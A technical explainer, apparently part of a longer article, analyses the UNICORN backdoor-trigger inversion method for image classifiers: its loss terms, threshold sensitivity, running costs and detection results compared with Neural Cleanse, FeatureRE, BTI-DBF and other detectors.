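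The idea was tested on one ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with a patch backdoor. When all features except those most sensitive to the real trigger were replaced with features from 100 randomly chosen clean images, the model still predicted the target label 95.32% of the time.

The experiment uses a single model with the simplest kind of trigger, so it provides little evidence about warps or quantization, which alter the whole image and may affect more of the features. It also has no control. If features from ordinary photographs of the target class forced the label almost as often, the 95.32% would mostly reflect how classifiers combine features rather than what a backdoor does to them.

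The FeatureRE paper offers broader but less direct support. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of ResNet18 models with six kinds of backdoor, including a filter, a warp and the input-aware attack. Two axes showed the main variation among clean images, and the third showed the activity of the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Unlike clean images, most triggered images had similar values on the third axis and so formed a flat sheet. However, the third axis used neurons selected for their response to the trigger, so some separation was expected. An attacker can also train a model to avoid the pattern. Doing so cut FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also weakened the attack somewhat.

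In two experiments with related methods, detection worked better when the model was split late. FeatureRE's average detection accuracy over four attacks rose from 86.50% with a split at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.75% with a split at the last. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced BTI-DBF, a search that also uses a feature mask, in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*. Against the input-aware attack, BTI-DBF identified the target label in 100% of trials with a split at the last layer, but in only 16% with a split at the fifteenth. They suggest that networks need more layers to memorize complicated triggers.

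A search could look for other internal signs of a backdoor, such as unusually direct paths through the network. Wang and colleagues rejected that sign because extracting it took 373 seconds per model, compared with 0.36 seconds for the disentanglement loss, and the search would have to repeat the extraction at every step.

### Weights that switch on and off

The weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ are 200, 10, 10 and 1, respectively, while their constraints are violated. When a constraint holds, its weight becomes 0, which removes its term from the loss. The target-label loss always has full weight.

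During a violation, the loss rises by 2 for each extra 0.01 of cycle error and by 0.1 for each 0.01 drop in SSIM. It also rises by 0.1 for each extra percentage point of mask, if the mask size is a share of the representation. The search will therefore allow a larger mask or a less similar picture much more readily than a larger cycle error.

Once a constraint is met, satisfying it by a wider margin does not lower the loss. If a larger mask helps reach the target label, the mask can grow to 10% before the penalty returns. The finished trigger may therefore lie close to several limits. In Neural Cleanse, an unusually small mask indicates a backdoor, but in UNICORN the masks for infected and uninfected labels could both end near 10%.

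The switching also makes the total loss misleading. The table shows two optimization steps with invented values. The number after each arrow is the term's contribution to the loss.

| Term | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target-label loss | 1.20 → 1.20 | 1.10 → 1.10 |
| Cycle error | 0.020 → 4.00 | 0.012 → 2.40 |
| Mask size | 12% → 1.20 | 11% → 1.10 |
| SSIM | 0.84 → −8.40 | 0.86 → 0 |
| Disentanglement cross-entropy, with a feature mask of 10% | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.45 → 0 |
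| Total | −1.30 | 4.60 |

Every measure improves, yet the total rises from −1.30 to 4.60 because SSIM enters the loss with a minus sign. When SSIM crosses 0.85, its contribution of −8.40 is removed, which outweighs all the other gains. A program that saved the step with the lowest total would keep step 1, the worse of the two. It would be better to save the step with the lowest target-label loss among those that meet every constraint.

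Alternatively, the loss could count only the amount by which each term misses its threshold. The cycle error at step 1 would then contribute 200 × (0.020 − 0.01), or 2.00. Excluding the size of the feature mask, the total would fall from 3.60 to 1.60, correctly reflecting the improvement. Gradient descent would behave the same way, because subtracting a constant does not change the gradient.

The penalty on the size of the feature mask m′ has no separate condition that turns it on or off. It is part of L_dis, so it also disappears when the cross-entropy falls below 0.5. Taken literally, the formula would then let m′ grow beyond 10%, although Wang and colleagues say that they constrain its size.

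In the search for the 1977 filter, the other four terms improved as smoothly as the cycle error. Wang and colleagues plot each term separately, which is more useful than plotting only the total, though the plots cover only one search.

### What disentanglement adds

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the constraint by running the search with and without it on EfficientNet-B0 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each recovered trigger by its ASR-Inv, the attack success rate on images that the search had not used.

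| Attack | Real trigger | Recovered without disentanglement | Recovered with disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.92% | 68.08% | 98.95% |
| Blended overlay | 99.70% | 64.64% | 97.89% |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 98.71% | 68.78% | 95.99% |
| 1977 filter | 98.46% | 63.20% | 92.42% |
| Kelvin filter | 99.31% | 55.42% | 95.54% |
| Moon filter | 98.67% | 70.50% | 91.41% |
| Warp | 98.69% | 58.82% | 85.93% |
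| Quantization | 99.18% | 70.54% | 95.89% |

The mean ASR-Inv is 94.25% with the constraint and about 65% without it. (The paper's text gives 64.56% for the mean without the constraint, but the eight values in its table average 65.00%.) The gain exceeds 20 percentage points for every attack, so it is unlikely to be noise, even though the results come from one architecture and the paper reports no repeated runs.

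Removing a constraint makes the trigger less successful, which seems odd at first because the search can still choose any trigger it could before, as well as others. The best achievable target-label loss on the images used in the search therefore cannot get worse.

One explanation is overfitting. Two U-Nets have enough parameters to learn a separate adversarial change for each of the 100 clean images, and these changes would fail on new images. The disentanglement term makes this harder because it combines features from different images, and the trigger's features must produce the target label in all 9,900 ordered pairs.

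Another explanation is that gradient descent fails to find the better triggers without the disentanglement term, which gives the search a direct signal about which internal features to activate. Measuring the success rate on the search images as well would distinguish the two explanations. A rate near 100% on those images would indicate overfitting, while a rate near 65% would indicate that the search had failed to find a better trigger. Wang and colleagues report only the results on unseen images.

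The same constraint helps Neural Cleanse much less. When they added it to a search for the 1977 filter on ResNet18, ASR-Inv rose from 63.63% to 70.35% and detection accuracy from 52.5% to 55.0%. Their explanation is that a pixel mask and pattern cannot represent the filter, so better guidance about features helps little.

These results suggest that the transformation and the constraint depend on each other. For the 1977 filter, UNICORN without disentanglement reaches 63.20%, no better than plain Neural Cleanse, while the full method reaches 92.42% on EfficientNet-B0 and 96.54% on ResNet18. For the patch, the flexible search without the constraint reaches 68.08%, while Neural Cleanse reaches 92.40%. These comparisons mix two architectures, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but they fit the idea that a more expressive trigger function makes results worse unless it is constrained.

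Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in BTI-DBF, which uses a mask to separate ordinary features from suspicious ones before searching for a trigger. Without that separation, the target identification rate fell from 100% to 68% for a patch and from 100% to 24% for a warp. BTI-DBF learns how many features to select. UNICORN fixes the share at about 10% and does not report results for other shares.

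Nobody has published an equivalent test for UNICORN's other terms. Wang and colleagues did not remove the cycle error or the mask limit, so the best evidence about them comes from experiments that only loosened them.

### Sensitivity to the thresholds

Wang and colleagues tested the thresholds by changing them one at a time on EfficientNet-B0 and CIFAR-10. They measured the cosine similarity between the features that the real and recovered triggers produce, where a value of 1 means that the features point in the same direction. In Sun's terms, ASR-Inv measures whether a recovered trigger is successful, and feature similarity is one measure of whether it is faithful.

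| Setting changed | Patch | 1977 filter | Warp | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (defaults) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Cycle error below 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Mask below 1% | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mask below 20% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SSIM above 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| SSIM above 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Disentanglement below 1 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
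| Disentanglement below 5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Disentanglement below 10 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 2 clean images per class | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 5 clean images per class | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 50 clean images per class | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The cycle error matters least. Allowing ten times as much error lowers the similarity by 0.04 to 0.08, and halving the limit to 0.005 changes it by at most 0.02. An exact inverse may therefore be less important in practice than the formal definition implies.

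Results barely differ between SSIM thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90, but similarity falls at lower and higher values. At 0.65, the search can find more changes unrelated to the backdoor. At 0.95, the constraint may exclude the real trigger, so the search would have to find a fainter one.

The disentanglement results drop sharply between thresholds of 1 and 5, which the cross-entropy scale explains. A model that assigns equal probability to ten labels has a cross-entropy of 2.30. A threshold of 5 allows a higher cross-entropy than that, so the penalty switches off long before the trigger's features favour the target label.

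The similarity is 0.46 with a mask limit of 1% and 0.88 with a limit of 10%. This is harder to explain, because a 3 × 3 patch covers 0.9% of a 32 × 32 image, so the 1% limit would be enough if the networks left the pixels unchanged. Perhaps P spreads the patch over more of the representation, or perhaps the search needs a larger mask to make progress. Wang and colleagues also tested larger patches.

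| Patch | Share of image | Mask below 1% | Below 3% | Below 5% | Below 10% | Below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.9% | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 6 × 6 | 3.5% | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 9 × 9 | 7.9% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

At the default limit of 10%, similarity declines as the patch grows, and the largest patch does slightly better with a limit of 20%. SSIM may contribute to the decline. If the scoring program centres a window on every pixel, a 3 × 3 patch in the corner overlaps 64 of the 1,024 windows, and a 9 × 9 patch overlaps 196. If all of these windows scored 0, the average would be 0.94 for the small patch and 0.81 for the large one, which is below the limit of 0.85. The true scores would usually be higher, because pixels near the edge of a window have little weight in its score.

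Ten clean images per class are enough for all four attacks, and five are enough for the patch. Using fifty brings almost no improvement. FeatureRE's detection accuracy also dropped when Wang and colleagues gave it fewer than ten images per class, and they mention overfitting as a possible cause.

Wang and colleagues give no baseline for these scores, such as the similarity between the features of triggered and clean images, so it is unclear how good the 0.69 for quantization is. Results from other searches also conflict on how much closeness matters. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) found that recovering a trigger more precisely went along with better detection and repair. Xu and colleagues, however, found cases where a recovered trigger's features were close to the real ones but the trigger pointed to the wrong label.

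### Choosing thresholds without knowing the trigger

A defender cannot repeat the sensitivity tests on a suspect model, because measuring feature similarity requires the real trigger. The published defaults are a reasonable start, because for each of the four attacks they give the best similarity in the tests of the four thresholds or come within 0.01 of it. But if Wang and colleagues used these attacks to choose the defaults, the results are weak evidence of how well the defaults would suit an unfamiliar attack.

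Loosening the thresholds tends to reduce missed backdoors but increase false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran FeatureRE on 20 clean models and 20 backdoored with the input-aware attack, and varied the limit on how far the trigger could change the image. At the strictest setting, 0.05, FeatureRE missed two backdoored models and raised no false alarms. At the loosest, 0.35, it found all 20 but also flagged three clean models. A defender who can investigate false alarms might therefore prefer looser limits.

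Defenders can set some thresholds according to how the model will be used. The SSIM limit is based on the assumption that the attacker wants to avoid notice. That makes sense if people look at the images, but an attacker has less need for subtlety if the classifier runs unattended, so a lower limit would be safer there. Xu and colleagues tell defenders to set BTI-DBF's limit on image changes according to their needs or their knowledge of likely attacks, which is of little use to someone who has no idea what the attack might be. The best range for BTI-DBF's limit was 0.2 to 0.3, and performance could fall outside it.

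The disentanglement threshold is easier to set because the defender can compare it with the cross-entropy of a uniform guess, which is 2.30 for ten labels and 5.30 for 200. The threshold should be well below that value, and 0.5 or 1 is low enough in both cases.

A defender with enough computing power could also calibrate the thresholds by training some clean models of the same architecture, planting several kinds of backdoor in others, and choosing the thresholds that best separate the two groups. This would reveal thresholds so loose that clean models also yield successful triggers, but it would not guarantee good results on kinds of trigger the defender had not planted.

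Another option is to run the search at several SSIM limits, such as 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and compare the ASR-Inv for each label. If one label remains easy to reach as the limit tightens while the others become difficult, that label is suspect. This would restore something like Neural Cleanse's comparison between labels, using visible change instead of mask size, but each extra limit requires another full set of searches. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

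## Running the search and what it costs

Like Neural Cleanse, UNICORN runs one search for every label the model can output. Each search trains a new pair of U-Nets while the model stays frozen. For a ten-label classifier of small images, the whole scan takes roughly 20 minutes on one graphics card. With more labels and larger images, it can take days or weeks.

### The procedure

In the pseudocode below, f is the suspect model, h is the part of it up to the last convolutional layer, and g is the rest.

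```
freeze f
split the clean images into a search set S and a held-out set V

for each label y:
    initialize P, Q, the mask m, the pattern t and the feature mask m'
    for each epoch:
        for each batch x from S:
            z  = P(x)
            r  = Q(z)                       # reconstruction
            x' = Q((1 - m) * z + m * t)     # triggered images
            a  = h(x')
            c  = h(different clean images)  # compute once and store
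            compute the target-label loss from g(a)
            compute the cycle error from r, the size of m, and SSIM(x', x)
            compute the disentanglement loss from g(m' * a + (1 - m') * c)
            set the weight of every satisfied constraint to 0
            add the terms; update P, Q, m, t and m' together
        if all constraints hold and the target-label loss is the lowest so far:
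            save P, Q, m and t
    ASR-Inv[y] = share of V that f labels y when the saved trigger is applied
```

Wang and colleagues optimize all the components at the same time, including the networks and the masks. They do not say which step's trigger to keep. The saving rule above does not use the total loss, because that loss can rise when a constraint is met.

The loss does not use the labels of the ten clean images per class, so a defender could search with unlabelled photographs of the right kind and balance the classes using the model's own predictions.

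Unlabelled photographs would also help by enlarging the held-out set. Wang and colleagues measure ASR-Inv on the dataset's test images, of which CIFAR-10 has 10,000. A defender who has only 100 images and sets aside 20 gets a much less precise estimate. A trigger with a true success rate of 80% would score above 90% on 20 images in about 7% of trials.

Excluding images of class y from the held-out set is also worthwhile, because the model already assigns them to y and they count as successes whatever the trigger does. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that works on 89% of the other images would score about 90% if images of class y were included.

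The same search can run on an encoder, a network that turns images into features that others build classifiers on. An encoder doesn't output labels, so Wang and colleagues replaced the target-label loss with a term that pulls the features of triggered images towards those of one reference image. To test the recovered triggers, they trained classifiers on a backdoored encoder. Across three target classes, the recovered triggers succeeded 97.01% of the time on average, compared with 97.87% for the real ones. The reference images came from the classes the attack targeted. A defender who didn't know those classes would have to run a separate search for each reference image they tried.

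### Settings that the paper leaves open

The UNICORN paper gives the thresholds and weights, but not the optimizer or the number of epochs (passes through the search images). The code for *FeatureRE* (2022), an earlier search by the same group, RUSSS, offers some guidance. Its example command for CIFAR-10 uses a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 256 images and 1% of the training set (500 images). Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, would be a reasonable optimizer to try first.

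The best available figure for the number of epochs comes from another team, Xu and colleagues, who compared UNICORN with BAN, their own detector that perturbs the model's weights. They ran UNICORN for 40 epochs per label on 1% of the training set. They ran FeatureRE for 400 epochs and Neural Cleanse for 100.

The number of updates per epoch depends on the number of images. In batches of 256, 40 epochs give 40 updates with 100 images, 80 with 500 and 400 with 2,500. Forty updates is very few for training two U-Nets, so a defender with little data should use smaller batches or set the number of updates rather than the number of epochs.

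Gradient descent can push a mask value below 0 or above 1, and a reimplementation could easily mishandle this. The FeatureRE code prevents it by storing an unrestricted number v for each entry of the feature mask and computing the entry as 0.5 + 0.5 tanh(v), apart from a tiny correction. A v of 0 gives 0.5, a v of 2 gives 0.98, and a v of −2 gives 0.02. The same method works for m.

The scale of the images also matters. Before the U-Net receives an image, the code subtracts the dataset's average colour and divides by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If a UNICORN program measures the cycle error on these scaled images as an average absolute difference, the limit of 0.01 becomes about four times stricter, allowing an error of about 0.6 colour steps out of 255 instead of 2.5. SSIM also assumes a known range of values, so a program should convert images back to ordinary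 colours before computing it.

### Where the time goes

Each step of Neural Cleanse blends the pattern into a batch of images, runs the suspect model once and sends the gradient back through it. Each step of UNICORN does all this and also runs the U-Net P once and the U-Net Q twice, once on the untouched representation for the cycle error and once on the overwritten one. It also runs the last part of the suspect model a second time, on the mixed features. The suspect model's weights never change, but the gradient must pass through the model to reach the U-Nets.

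A program can avoid some of this work by computing the clean images' features once and reusing them for every label, since they stay the same throughout the scan. The FeatureRE code draws its comparison features at random from a stored set of this kind. Unlike UNICORN's formula, it does not exclude the image's own features, but with 100 images it would draw them only about 1% of the time.

The suspect model's architecture can affect running time more than any of this. Using the same dataset, Xu and colleagues timed FeatureRE at 297.74 seconds on a ResNet18 and 6,053.62 seconds on a DenseNet121, a deeper network. FeatureRE's time rose 20-fold, while BAN's rose only from 55.95 to 134.10 seconds. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it suggests that an estimate based on ResNet18 could be far too low for another model, at least for searches that train a U-Net.

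### Measured run times

The published measurements of UNICORN's speed are ratios to other methods, so it helps to set them beside the absolute times for related searches.

| Search | Model and data | Run time | Hardware | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 times Neural Cleanse | Server with six Quadro RTX 6000 cards | Wang and colleagues |
| UNICORN | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | More than 20 times BTI-DBF | One RTX 3090 Ti | Xu and colleagues, for BTI-DBF |
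| BTI-DBF | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 60 seconds | One RTX 3090 Ti | Xu and colleagues, for BTI-DBF |
| BTI-DBF | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 76.90 seconds | Machine with RTX A6000 and A5000 cards | Xu and colleagues, for BAN |
| FeatureRE | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 297.74 seconds | Machine with RTX A6000 and A5000 cards | Xu and colleagues, for BAN |
| FeatureRE | ResNet18, 200 ImageNet classes | More than 2 hours per label | Machine with RTX A6000 and A5000 cards | Xu and colleagues, for BAN |

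Based on the second and third rows together, a UNICORN scan of ten labels takes about 1,200 seconds or a little more, about two minutes per label.

The ratios of 2.7 and 20 differ because they compare UNICORN with different methods. Neural Cleanse, like UNICORN, searches every label, so the ratio between them mostly reflects the time spent running the U-Nets and the number of steps. BTI-DBF runs a single search for the whole model. With ten labels, UNICORN runs ten searches, each taking about twice as long as all of BTI-DBF, which gives the ratio of 20. With 43 labels, the same reasoning would give a ratio of about 86.

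The amount of data also differs. Xu and colleagues gave every method 2,500 images (5% of the training set), while UNICORN usually uses 100. With the same number of epochs, a search on 100 images could take much less than two minutes. Wang and colleagues do not say how many epochs they ran to get their own ratio, and the number could change it considerably. For example, if Neural Cleanse ran for 100 epochs and UNICORN for 40, as in the BAN experiments, a ratio of 2.7 would mean that each UNICORN epoch took nearly seven times as long as a Neural Cleanse epoch.

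### More labels and larger images

A full scan takes two minutes per label. An image 224 pixels wide, the usual size for ImageNet models, has 49 times as many pixels as one 32 pixels wide, and the last column assumes that the scan takes 49 times as long.

| Labels | 32-pixel images | 224-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 16 hours |
| 43 | 1.4 hours | 2.9 days |
| 200 | 6.7 hours | 14 days |
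| 1,000 | 33 hours | 68 days |

The factor of 49 is reasonable for the U-Nets, which process the image at full resolution. It is probably too high for the suspect model, because many ImageNet classifiers shrink the image in their first few layers.

FeatureRE also trains a U-Net for each label, so its running times offer a rough check. It took about 30 seconds per label on CIFAR-10 and more than two hours per label on the 200 ImageNet classes, at least 240 times as long. The larger images account for a factor of 49. The search set was probably also larger, by a factor of 5.2, because 1% of the training data is 2,600 images for ImageNet and 500 for CIFAR-10. Together, the two factors give 255, close to the measured increase. Xu and colleagues estimated that scanning all 200 classes with FeatureRE would take more than 400 hours, and they left FeatureRE and UNICORN out of their detection tests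 on larger datasets.

Other evidence suggests a smaller increase in running time. BTI-DBF, which trains one U-Net for the whole model, took 75 times as long on the 200 ImageNet classes as on CIFAR-10. The BTI-DBF paper also reports UNICORN's results for five attacks on a 100-class ImageNet subset with 224-pixel images. If those results came from 50 full scans per attack, as on CIFAR-10, two minutes per label would add up to 35 days on the paper's single GPU. Multiplying by 49 for the larger images would make it 4.7 years. So either running time grows much more slowly than the pixel count, or the scans were shorter.

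If a defender collects ten images per class and fixes the number of epochs, the total search time grows with the square of the number of classes. With 200 classes rather than ten, there are 20 times as many labels to search, and each epoch takes 20 times as long because it covers 2,000 images instead of 100. The defender can avoid this by fixing the number of updates. The table's figure of two minutes per label is unaffected because it already covers 2,500 images.

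The searches for different labels are independent, so they can run in parallel. Six cards would cut the 6.7 hours for 200 labels to just over one hour. A defender who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor can also stop at the first label that meets the detection threshold. With ten labels in random order, this takes an average of 5.5 searches for a backdoored model if only the true target meets the threshold, and all ten for a clean model.

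### K-Arm scheduling

Most labels in a scan are not the target, so a full search on each one wastes time. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing this waste with a scheduler from *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021). The scheduler treats each label as an arm of a slot machine and decides, round by round, which label to search next.

Before each round, the scheduler draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above a threshold ε, the scheduler picks the label with the highest score. Otherwise it picks a label at random, so that labels whose triggers shrink slowly at first still get some rounds. The score depends on how small the label's trigger is now and how much it has shrunk in earlier rounds. Shrinkage slows as the search goes on, so the current size gradually matters more.

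As an invented example, suppose a full search takes 400 steps per label, and the scheduler gives every label 20 steps before using an ε of 0.3. With ten labels, the first stage takes 200 steps. The leading label then receives 73% of the later steps (70% by score and 3% by chance), so the scheduler runs about 520 more steps to give it the remaining 380. The total is about 720 steps, compared with 4,000 for searching every label in full. With 200 labels, the total is about 4,540 instead of 80,000, and 4,000 of those steps are the first 20 for each label. Both totals assume that the true target leads from the start.

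In searches for pixel patterns, the scheduler's savings seem to come with little loss in ASR-Inv. When Wang and colleagues ran K-Arm and Neural Cleanse against the same eight attacks on ResNet18, the mean ASR-Inv was 74.1% for K-Arm and 74.4% for Neural Cleanse. They did not test the scheduler with UNICORN's own search, where two additional problems arise.

The main problem is the score, because UNICORN's mask for the true target need not be smaller than the others. A scheduler would need another measure of progress, such as the target-label loss among steps that meet the constraints. That loss could be unreliable early on, when the U-Nets have not yet learned to reconstruct the images. A label whose trigger is a warp might improve slowly at first and then get very few steps. With 200 labels and an ε of 0.3, a label without the best score gets only 0.15% of the steps.

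The other problem is storage. A program can pause a Neural Cleanse search on CIFAR-10 by saving a mask and a pattern, about 4,000 numbers, but to pause a UNICORN search it must save, for each label, two U-Nets and the optimizer's records for every weight.

### Mixed precision

Wang and colleagues also suggest mixed-precision training, which does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keeps 32-bit numbers for the parts that need more precision. It can make each step faster and use less memory, which allows larger batches. They report no measurements of this either.

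Rounding to 16 bits could hide the small differences the search depends on. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.0005 apart, which is fine enough to store an image with a quantization trigger because one colour step is 0.0039. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has gaps of 0.0039 in the same range, so it can only just separate neighbouring colours, and rounding errors could build up over the many layers of two U-Nets.

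SSIM is more sensitive to 16-bit rounding. Programs often compute the contrast in a window by subtracting the square of the average from the average of the squares. In a flat area with a brightness of 0.8, both quantities are about 0.64. A faint texture with a standard deviation of 0.01 makes them differ by only 0.0001, which is smaller than the gap between adjacent 16-bit values near 0.64, so the texture would disappear from the score. A safer approach would be to compute SSIM and the cycle error in 32 bits and use 16 bits for the networks, then repeat the search for the most suspicious labels in full precision.

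### Signs of a failed run

A low ASR-Inv for every label can mean that the model is clean or that the search failed. A high ASR-Inv for every label is just as ambiguous. The following signs help tell a bad run from a real result.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle error stays above its limit | The target-label loss pulls P and Q away from reconstruction | Train P and Q on reconstruction alone, then add the other terms |
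| Triggered images look washed out | The SSIM limit is too loose, or the search ends before meeting it | Raise the limit or the weight on SSIM, and keep colours within the valid range |
| The trigger works on the search images but not on held-out ones | Overfitting | Add clean images or use smaller U-Nets |
| Every label succeeds | The constraints allow ordinary adversarial changes | Tighten the SSIM and disentanglement limits |
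| No label succeeds | The model is clean, the search is too short, or the constraints are too strict | Run the same search on a model with a known backdoor |

Comparing Q(P(x)) with the triggered image helps explain why images look washed out. If the reconstruction is already pale, the U-Nets are the cause and a stricter mask limit will not help. If only the triggered image is pale, the overwrite is the cause. Training P and Q on reconstruction first would also save time, since every label could start from the same networks, though nobody seems to have tested this with UNICORN.

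Xu and colleagues ran into the last two problems in the table while preparing the BAN comparison. FeatureRE's default settings failed even on simple patches, so they loosened its constraints. With UNICORN's defaults, the search found a working trigger in every model, including the clean ones, so they changed the bounds to 0.01 for the mask size, 0.1 for the SSIM loss and 0.5 for a quantity they call the loss std.

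They describe this as slightly increasing the thresholds, but a mask limit of 1% is a tenth of the 10% limit in the UNICORN paper. The program they used may have had different defaults from the paper or measured the mask differently. If the limit was 1%, it may have weakened the search, because Wang and colleagues found that recovered triggers matched the real ones much less closely at that setting. With the new bounds, UNICORN still flagged 6 of 20 clean ResNet18 models.

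A defender who lacks the resources to calibrate the thresholds on many models can still catch both problems by first scanning two models with the suspect model's architecture, one clean and one with a planted backdoor. At two minutes per label, the two scans add 40 minutes for a ten-label classifier.

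## Deciding whether a recovered transformation means a backdoor

A finished scan produces one ASR-Inv for each label. Wang and colleagues call a model infected if any label's ASR-Inv exceeds 90%, and clean otherwise.

Neural Cleanse instead compares the labels with each other. If every label of a ten-label model reached 95%, this comparison would find no outlier, but the 90% rule would flag the model. The fixed threshold also makes the verdict depend on the search settings, since more steps or looser constraints can push a clean model past 90%.

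### Four questions about a recovered trigger

Researchers have judged UNICORN by four different questions.

- Does the recovered trigger work? ASR-Inv answers this for one label at a time.
- Does it name the true target? The target identification rate is the share of trials in which the recovered trigger points to the attacker's label.
- Does it resemble the planted trigger inside the model? Researchers compare the features that the two triggers produce, using cosine similarity or distance.
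- Does the search stay quiet on clean models? The false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

On a suspect model, the defender can measure only ASR-Inv. The other three measures need models whose history the tester knows.

A recovered trigger can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the BTI-DBF experiments, Xu and colleagues recovered triggers from models backdoored with a warp. Neural Cleanse's triggers were closer to the real ones in feature distance than UNICORN's (0.41 against 0.50), but they pointed to the true target in 16% of trials, compared with 86% for UNICORN.

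### The original results

Wang and colleagues measured ASR-Inv for the true target label on ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Blended overlay | 90.75% | 99.74% |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 89.69% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 97.50% |
| Warp | 61.90% | 99.95% |
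| Quantization | 55.83% | 99.33% |

UNICORN's advantage is small for the three pixel-space attacks and large for the other five. Its average over nine architectures and two datasets was 95.60%. Five of the 88 combinations of attack, architecture and dataset fell below 90%, and the lowest was 82.29%, for quantization on MobileNetV2. The 90% rule would miss such a model unless another label passed.

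All these figures come from backdoored models. To test detection, Wang and colleagues also scanned clean ones, again using ResNet18 and CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | UNICORN's accuracy | Neural Cleanse's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1977 filter | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Warp | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 92.5% | 67.5% |

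UNICORN missed two of the 20 warped models, so no label in either model had an ASR-Inv above 90%. The 99.95% ASR-Inv for warps therefore does not hold for every warped model.

The paper describes 20 clean models for each attack, which would make 60 in total. However, each of the five methods compared has the same number of false alarms for every attack (TABOR, for example, always has three). A clean model carries no attack, so Wang and colleagues probably used the same 20 clean models throughout. If so, the evidence is one false alarm in 20 models, not three in 60, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.1% to 25%.

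### Three outside tests

Three other teams have tested UNICORN while proposing rivals to it.

For BTI-DBF, Xu and colleagues trained ten models per attack, each with a different target label, and ran UNICORN five times on each model with its default settings, for a total of 50 trials per attack. They applied the recovered triggers to images and guessed that the target was the label the model returned most often. They used no alarm threshold and did not run UNICORN on clean models, so the test measures only how well the search identifies the target label in a backdoored model.

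The BAN team used UNICORN to scan 20 clean models and 20 models per attack for each of three architectures. They used their changed bounds because UNICORN's defaults had flagged every model. If the SSIM loss is 1 minus SSIM, their bound of 0.1 requires an SSIM of at least 0.90, which is stricter than UNICORN's 0.85. They counted every model that UNICORN flagged, regardless of which label it identified as the target.

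The latest of the three tests appeared in December 2025 in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, which proposes a method called CSO. The test used ten clean models and ten backdoored models per attack, with five runs on each model, UNICORN's default settings and the 90% rule. Success on a backdoored model required both an alarm and the correct target. The researchers also made the attacks hard to detect by poisoning only enough data to reach an attack success rate of around 90%.

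The table compares the results on CIFAR-10. All the models are ResNet18 or a close variant of it.

| Models | Wang and colleagues: flagged | BAN tests: flagged | BTI-DBF tests: target named | CSO tests: flagged with the right target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95% | 90% | 100% | 54% |
| Blended trigger | Not tested | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| Warp | 90% | 100% | 86% | 56% |
| Input-aware pattern | Not tested | 55% | 18% | 34% |
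| Quantization | Not tested | 85% | 34% | 40% |
| Clean models (any alarm) | 5% | 30% | Not tested | 48% |

The blended trigger in the CSO tests was a faint 3 × 3 patch, while the other two teams blended noise into the whole image.

UNICORN's lead over Neural Cleanse at naming the target disappears on GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic signs, but remains on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the BTI-DBF tests on GTSRB, UNICORN scored 34% for warps and 18% for quantization, while Neural Cleanse scored 36% and 18%. On the ImageNet subset, UNICORN scored 28% for warps and 42% for quantization, while Neural Cleanse scored 20% and 4%. UNICORN's scores for warps and quantization are above random guessing, which would give about 2% on GTSRB and 1% on the ImageNet subset, but they are too low for a defender to rely on the label it names. For patches, UNICORN scored at least 92% on every dataset.

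In the BAN tests, UNICORN's results varied with the architecture. Over the five attacks, it flagged 85 of 100 backdoored ResNet18 models, 84 of 100 VGG16 models and 74 of 100 DenseNet121 models. Of the 20 clean models for each architecture, it wrongly flagged 6, 6 and 8 respectively. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 clean models.

These false alarms make the detection rates less informative. UNICORN flagged 8 of 20 DenseNet121 models with the quantization attack and the same number of clean ones, so its alarms there did not help distinguish models with that attack from clean models. On ResNet18, it flagged 11 of 20 models with the input-aware attack and 6 of 20 clean ones. If the two true rates were equal, a difference at least that large would occur about 20% of the time.

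### Why the tests disagree

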